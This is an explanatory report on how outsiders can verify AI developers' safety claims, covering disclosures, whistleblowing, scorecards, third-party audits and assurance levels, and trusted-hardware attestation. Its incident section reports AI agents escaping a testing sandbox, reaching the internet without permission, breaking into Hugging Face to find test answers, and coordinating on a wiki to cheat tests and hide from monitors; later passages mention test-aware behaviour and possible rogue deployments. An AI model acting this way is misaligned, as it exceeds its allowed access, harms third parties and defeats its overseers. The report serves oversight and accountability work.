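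Companies also keep promises, but kept promises rarely make news, so these cases can't show how often promises fail. In early September 2026, OpenAI promised to publish, within weeks, a framework for reporting misalignment incidents. By September 16 it had published the framework and disclosed six new incidents, as The New York Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported. Readers could confirm that the framework had been published, but not that OpenAI had disclosed every incident.

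### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI made that promise after a summer in which other people were the first to disclose much of the important information about its models. In July 2026 it was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, because they had reasoned that it might store the answers to their test.

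Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only later and disclosed its role on July 21.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) lists the main findings of OpenAI's technical report of August 26. The agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had run code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI had little to gain by inventing such damaging details, so they are more believable than a favorable test result would be. However, a company can still choose which unfavorable facts to publish.

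OpenAI also admitted that, in hindsight, some warning signs could have prompted an earlier response. About a month before June 27, an internal team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue.

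Another part of the story came out only through journalists. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI responded to the reporting by saying that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on problems that people reported.

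OpenAI had also kept quiet about a related incident. Its agents had spent about two months using a little-visited German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. It said the incident was similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such events.

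No US law required OpenAI to disclose either incident. SB 53 covers only incidents that cause serious harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI did send the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

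In a September 9 letter, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization. He also objected that OpenAI had given outside investigators data on only one week.

A victim, a group of independent researchers and several journalists did much of the detecting in these cases, and all of them needed some luck. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, Hugging Face would have had nothing to detect. Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after OpenAI's announcement that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, which suggests that a company's silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

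### Whistleblowing as a check

Employees are the most likely to know that a company's statement is false, and California's SB 53 relies heavily on them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

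An employee who considers speaking up also has to weigh the risks, which may be serious. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts. The three believe that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him the reason only verbally and without details. OpenAI says that all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

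Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because each side asks the public to take its word. The effect on other employees may be the same either way, since anyone who believes the three, or is unsure, has a reason to be more careful about talking to an evaluator.

SB 53's legal protection for whistleblowers is also narrower than it might appear, because the legislature removed contractors from it before passing the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. A company's policy can also protect whistleblowers less than its text suggests. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but finds that Meta has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

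### Outside scorecards

Several outside organizations grade developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, publishes the best-known scorecard about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release. Seven independent experts then graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for existential risks.

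| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The experts are independent, but most of their evidence comes from the companies' own publications and from a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". Some of the evidence is stronger, such as the results of outside safety benchmarks and investigative journalism. For the rest, averaging the seven experts' opinions can reduce errors of judgement but cannot correct a false statement that they have all read.

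The Hugging Face incident is an example. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and singled out OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment. OpenAI later said that its staff had already seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI had not published this, so the graders could not have considered it.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models. In the December 2025 edition, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, as Stanford HAI reports. The index is reliable as a measure of disclosure, because it is easy to check whether a company has disclosed something. It does not measure whether the disclosures are true, so a company could score well by publishing a lot of inaccurate information. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted the reports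 on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

Scorecards can still strengthen the incentive condition. They make it easier to notice a missing document or a weakened promise, and a poor grade can damage a company's reputation. But a claim that appears in a scorecard remains self-attested unless somebody has examined the evidence behind it.

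### The case for taking companies at their word

Self-attestation has advantages. Developers know the most about their models, and they can publish a finding the day they make it, whereas an auditor would first need access and time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposed a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 later adopted. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to be sure which rules will work, so acting early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave society exposed. Under its proposal, companies would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies would gain the power to check it. The argument supports self-attestation as a starting point, provided that those checks follow.

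Companies also have reason to keep some details confidential. A full account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, and details of a dangerous-capability test could help someone who wants to cause harm. A short public statement avoids this problem but gives readers less to examine.

A published statement also gives critics a text to hold the company to. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework only because OpenAI had published one, and Blumenthal asked in a letter what OpenAI's safety committee had done to fulfil its public mandate. In its complaint, Florida pleads OpenAI's public statements from its own knowledge, but most other matters only "upon information and belief".

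This advantage depends on the company having written something specific. If critics and courts punish only broken promises, a company has a reason to promise little and word it vaguely. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, so nobody can accuse it of violating one. A law can require a framework, as California's does, but the company still writes the text. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law's demands were "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

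## What does a third-party audit establish?

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, which is the company's threshold for AI-assisted research. Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below a doubling, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

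METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, learned this, which the public version did not reveal, only because Anthropic had shared the private version and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

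An audit gives readers the judgement of someone who has seen evidence they can't see, so its value depends on what the auditor saw and was free to report.

### The steps of an audit

Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic process that can check a company's statements, its compliance with a standard, or both. The auditor decides on the criteria and scope, obtains access, gathers evidence, forms an opinion and publishes it.

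Criteria define what counts as passing. A doubling in the pace of progress can be measured in more than one way. METR also assessed for itself how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. If the criteria don't specify the method, a company can choose one that it passes, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to define their own measures.

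An audit's scope defines which systems, dates and parts of the company it covers. METR's review dealt with one section of the Risk Report and with the models Anthropic had on July 15, so it does not apply to a model Anthropic finished in September.

Auditors distinguish three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets them send it inputs and read its outputs, as a customer does. Gray-box access also lets them see some of its internal workings or records, and white-box access lets them examine everything, including the weights. An audit of a company also requires documents and interviews with staff.

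Some of the evidence in an audit comes from the auditor's own tests and some from the company. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests itself, with ten business days of access. The design of the tests also matters. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and such tests may reveal little about a model that can run code and work for hours unattended.

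The auditor then weighs the evidence and forms an opinion. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards provide for.

Companies often have the most control over an audit at the publication stage. For the Mythos 5.1 summary, Anthropic could review and edit METR's text. It could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes state in the review that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were better in one respect. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what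 was missing. METR disclosed in the assessment that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

Reports of an opinion can also leave out its qualifications. METR's central finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which is a broader claim.

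### Tests, reviews, compliance audits and certificates

The industry uses "third-party assessment" for several kinds of work, which allow a reader to conclude different things. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, says these assessments can help confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise.

A test of a model provides evidence about what the model can do or tends to do under certain conditions, but not about whether the company followed its own procedures. In a review of a risk report, the outsider checks whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion. The company has already decided which risks to discuss and which evidence to collect, so the reviewer may miss a danger that the company left out. METR distinguishes such a review from a full assessment, in which the evaluator builds its own case.

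A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its safety framework or a law. The auditor might check whether the right people approved a release and whether the required safeguards were working at the time. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a new Illinois law will require large developers to commission such an audit every year. A company can pass and still be unsafe if its framework's requirements are too weak.

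Certification goes further because the certifier declares that a product or organization meets a published standard, so customers can rely on the certificate without reading a report. Testing laboratories have long certified electrical goods. Certification requires a settled standard and a way to remove bad certifiers. Brundage and colleagues say that standards for assessing frontier AI are at an early stage, and they recommend an accreditation program for auditors.

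It also matters who hired the evaluator. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, classes contracted evaluators as second-party and reserves "third-party" for independent ones. By that standard, some of what companies call third-party evaluation is second-party.

### How much assurance?

Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, they do less work and usually conclude that they found no sign that the company's statement was materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to say that the statement is correct in all material respects. Even reasonable assurance does not guarantee that there was no fraud, though the public often assumes it does. Auditors call this misunderstanding the "expectations gap".

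Brundage and colleagues adapted this idea for frontier AI. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ in what the auditor can see, how much of the company the audit covers, and what a reader still has to take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Scope | What a reader must still trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of black-box access to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, plus a few internal documents | One system and the decisions about it | That the company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
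| AAL-2, moderate | Several months of gray-box access, with test logs, records of computing use, safety documents and staff interviews | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | That the parts sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of white-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring and the right to examine any decision | All the company's activities | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
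| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access, with tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice and physical checks of hardware | The whole company, including all its computers | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at AAL-1 might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could miss a capability that takes skill to bring out, and would probably not find out if the company's documents misdescribed its practice. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit.

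At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the one in use. The auditor can therefore catch carelessness or cherry-picked results, but could still miss a secret training run or a long-running effort to hide something. AAL-3 is meant to expose most concealment, and AAL-4 to withstand a well-funded company determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AAL-4 might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

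Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as it stood in December 2025 and called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. Most evaluators then had no more access than ordinary users. Those with more access usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and few looked at how the company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

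The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, require things that do not yet exist in working form. To rule out a hidden training run, an auditor must account for all the company's computing power, which Brundage and colleagues consider technically difficult. AAL-3 also needs automated monitoring that detects when a model has changed, an oversight body that can inspect the audit, and funding that does not come from the company. AAL-4 adds several audit teams that share no dependencies, software with formally verified logging, and laboratory tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

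### What outside evaluators have seen

METR has published evaluations of frontier models since March 2023, most of them in partnership with the developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. An AI system read the model's written reasoning and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The audit is typical of AAL-1 because the auditor's evidence depends partly on the company's word.

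Tests of this kind are becoming less informative as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, because the tasks were no longer hard enough. METR still judged, partly from additional evidence that Anthropic had shared, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR was describing this as a general problem in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

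Other evaluators specialize. A November survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists those that tested one developer's models before release. Apollo Research looked for covert and deceptive behavior. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested cyber, biological and chemical capabilities and safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested similar areas and tried to break through the safeguards. The evaluators could publish their findings after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. The company also published its own summary of the findings, and anyone who reads only that summary is relying on the company's word.

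The two government institutes have sometimes had more than black-box access, including access to internal documents and models' written reasoning. The institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. But an institute's main client may be governments rather than the public. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the institute's mission as providing governments with an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are.

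METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an outside reviewer can disagree in public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined an argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and agreed. In March 2026, METR again saw an unredacted report, this time on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and found the evidence "generally clearly represented" (METR, 2026).

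Two months later METR was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. That is different from concluding that the risk was high, but readers of the public report alone might not have noticed that the support was inadequate. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and promised to publish another review if the revision materially changed its opinion.

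Evaluators have also begun to work inside the companies. Charnock and colleagues describe the first such engagement, in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

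METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. None of the companies could have credibly made that claim about its competitors.

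The acceleration study at Anthropic is the most extensive of these engagements. It lasted 11 weeks. METR saw internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on staffing and training compute, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The study's length and range of evidence come closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and it investigated only one question.

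### What a clean opinion is worth

The more likely an auditor was to find a problem, the more a clean opinion should reassure people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 100 companies have materially breached their safety frameworks, and that auditors never accuse an innocent company. If the auditors catch half the breaches, they issue 90 clean opinions, 10 of them to companies with a breach, so a clean opinion reduces the chance of a breach from 20% to about 11%. If they catch 90% of the breaches, they issue 82 clean opinions, two of them wrong, and the chance falls to about 2%.

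In general, if *b* is the chance of a breach before the audit and *d* is the chance that the auditor detects and reports one, the chance that remains after a clean opinion is

b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b).

A narrow scope reduces *d*, however good the auditor is. If half of all breaches happen outside the scope, an auditor who catches 90% of the rest catches only 45% overall, and the remaining chance is about 12%. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. An auditor may examine the best-behaved product and miss an internal model with wider permissions. It may test a model by itself when the danger comes from combining it with other software. Or it may find the public service well protected but not check how the weights are stored, though a thief who took them could run the model without any safeguards. In each case the opinion is accurate about what the auditor examined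 but can mislead anyone who applies it to the whole company.

Audit findings also become outdated. Suppose the better audit has reduced the chance of a breach to about 2%, and that each month then adds a 2% chance of a new one. After a year, the chance of a breach is about 23%, higher than before the audit. Models can change within months. METR reported on Mythos 5 in June and on Mythos 5.1 in September, and Anthropic published a system card for Mythos 5.2 in November. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to the speed of change, with annual or semiannual reviews of management, a new review after each major release or incident, and automated monitoring of the software that customers use.

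Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, a possibility that Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August risk assessment.

### Do auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

The formula counts only the breaches that the auditor reports, so an auditor that finds 90% of breaches but reports only half of them is no more useful than one that finds and reports 45%. Auditors have a reason to withhold findings if the company chooses and pays them, because they could lose the next contract over a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop their frauds, as warnings of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

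The best evidence comes from a randomized trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator. Highly polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year. Under the existing rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper one would cost a typical textile plant about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

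The trial covered 473 plants over two years and assigned about half of them at random to a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

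The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the plants under the old system, to compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution. The ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

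Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reforms cut false reports by about 80%. The trial's figures also give a rough estimate of how often a passing result was correct under each system, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that were really over the limit | 44% | 39% |
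| Share of those that the auditor reported | 35% | 86% |
| Passing results that were false | 34% | 8% |

A passing result provided very little evidence under the old system but good evidence under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the central fund paid them, so the improvement was not due only to better auditors joining the reformed system.

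Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts reinforce one another, since higher pay without repeat measurements would let an auditor take the money and still file a false report. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two honest AI auditors might disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Still, the trial shows that certification and limits on how long an auditor can work for the same company may not be enough when the company picks and pays the auditor.

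In frontier AI, the pressure on evaluators may come more from their need for access than from money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. A company that dislikes METR's conclusions has no fee to withhold, but it could decline to invite METR back. METR's criticism of the February Risk Report is evidence that this risk has not silenced it. However, the public sees only the reviews that companies allow evaluators to publish, so published disagreements are weak evidence about any that a company might have blocked.

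Other evaluators do take developers' money. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. The developers had done 68% of them internally. The same few outside organizations appeared across different companies' system cards, and some of them received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard terms would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees US financial auditors, that could withdraw accreditation.

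Charnock and colleagues concentrate on access and publication. They want developers to show evaluators anything they ask for unless there is a specific reason to refuse. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavorable, and the evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. These terms would have helped METR's readers in October, when Anthropic had the power to veto the misalignment review.

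The Gujarat reforms would be harder to copy. Random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Few organizations can currently assess a frontier developer, and a single assessment may need experts in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia and hire specialist subcontractors, but warn that the field must grow quickly without lowering its standards. Repeat measurements would be easier to introduce. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, provided the company gave it the same access.

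### Do companies act on the findings?

The reformed audits in Gujarat also lowered average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. A heavily polluting plant that did nothing to reduce its emissions therefore risked a severe penalty if auditors reported them honestly.

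The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026, looked for a similar effect in frontier AI. Stephen Casper and three coauthors collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organizations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

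They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the warnings in the 86%. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would be counted as not responding. Brundage and colleagues say developers fixed problems after government testing, which shows that some fixes happen before release, when companies are less likely to announce them. But a customer who reads about a dangerous flaw and finds no public response can't tell whether the company fixed it, disputed it or did nothing.

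Publishing the response would remove much of this uncertainty. Charnock and colleagues want each developer to make a named senior employee accountable for responding to evaluators, to refer serious unresolved concerns to its board or another oversight body, and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would also have the evaluator check the repair. The developer would document what it changed and why, and the evaluator would test the system again to see whether the fix works where people use it and whether it has caused related problems. The developer and a public oversight body would receive the full findings. A business that uses the model would learn how it performs in that business's own setting, without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

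## What can trusted hardware attest?

A developer could repair a safeguard after an audit and switch it off the next day, and the auditor might not find out for months. Trusted hardware allows more frequent checks. A chip signs the code it has loaded, and an outsider can verify the signature without visiting the data center or seeing the company's secrets, although the signature can't show that the code makes anyone safer.

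### How remote attestation works

Checking such a signature from a distance is called remote attestation. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which also shields the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. If a company claims to run a published safety filter, the check goes as follows:

1. The manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The chip can sign with the secret key but does not reveal it.
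2. The chip loads the filter program and computes its measurement, a fingerprint (technically a hash) of the code.
3. The verifier asks for a report and sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and that number, so the company can't reuse last month's report.
4. The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report and that nobody has changed it since.
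5. The verifier compares the measurement with the expected value. If the source code is public, anyone can build the program and work out this value independently.

The program can also add data of its own to the report. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, add

d = Hash(x, r),

where *x* is the user's input and *r* is the response. The signature then covers one particular response as well as the program that produced it. A user who receives a different response will compute a different *d*, and the check will fail.

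Most people will never check a signature themselves. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, therefore distinguishes the verifier, which examines the evidence, from the relying party, which acts on the result. A regulator could check the signatures for the public, but the public would then have to trust the regulator too.

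A successful check also covers only the software's state at launch. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes it as evidence that the remote system "was launched with the approved software state". If the approved program has a security flaw, an attacker could take it over after launch without changing the measurement.

### From processors to AI accelerators

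The first TEEs protected a single program on an ordinary processor and had too little memory for most machine learning. Later designs, such as Intel's TDX, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. But large AI models run mainly on accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that does many calculations at once. If only the main processor has a TEE, the model is unprotected whenever it runs on the GPU.

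The H100 therefore has its own TEE. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that Nvidia fuses keys into the GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it checks the signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It then produces an attestation report, which a TEE on the server's main processor verifies. This extends the chain of evidence from the processor to the chip that runs the model.

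Extending the chain to a whole training run, which may use thousands of GPUs, is harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPU TEEs did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, but that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. Ansari repeated this limit in April 2026 but relied on the 2025 report, so newer chips may have overcome it. Ansari considers attestation on the H100 better suited to a bounded task on one GPU than to frontier training.

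### A safety test with secret questions

Developers do not want to give auditors their weights, and auditors want to keep their test questions private because a developer could train its model on them. *Attestable Audits*, by researchers at the University of Cambridge, addresses both concerns by running the test inside a TEE.

The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and the questions. The TEE then attests to the software it has loaded, so that the auditor and the developer can check it before they send anything. The auditor encrypts the test and the developer encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can decrypt them. The TEE runs the test and releases a single overall score. It also signs a record linking the score to the fingerprints of the weights, the test program and the questions, and adds the record to a public log.

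When a customer later uses the model, a TEE compares the weights it has loaded with the fingerprint in the log, and stops if they differ. Each response comes with a signature that links it to the tested model and its score. A developer therefore can't pass the test with one model and serve another under the same record. But customers can't see the questions, so they must rely on the auditor and the regulator to judge whether the test was any good.

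The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that runs on ordinary processors. They used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, and compressed it to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which measured general knowledge, summarization and toxic output.

| Setup | Tokens (words or parts of words) per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
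|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four processor cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no TEE, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Producing 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU, and would cost about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The TEE itself slowed the model by only about 10%, but it roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with the processor without a TEE. The researchers expect that a GPU with its own TEE could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they have not built one.

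Compression creates another problem, because the tested model is not quite the one the developer made. The TEE can do the compression itself and sign a record linking the two versions. This shows where the compressed model came from, but not that the two versions behave alike. In the prototype, the uncompressed model scored about seven points higher on the knowledge test, although it could also take in more text at once.

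### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks what an AI system writes or does and blocks anything that breaks its rules. People who use someone else's AI agent online usually can't tell whether its developer runs the guardrail it advertises. Jin and colleagues, from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, designed Proof-of-Guardrail to let users check.

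The developer first loads a public program containing the guardrail, and the TEE measures the program. The developer then loads its private agent into that program, which passes the agent's messages through the guardrail. The user receives a signed report with each response and can compare the measurement with the public code without seeing how the agent works.

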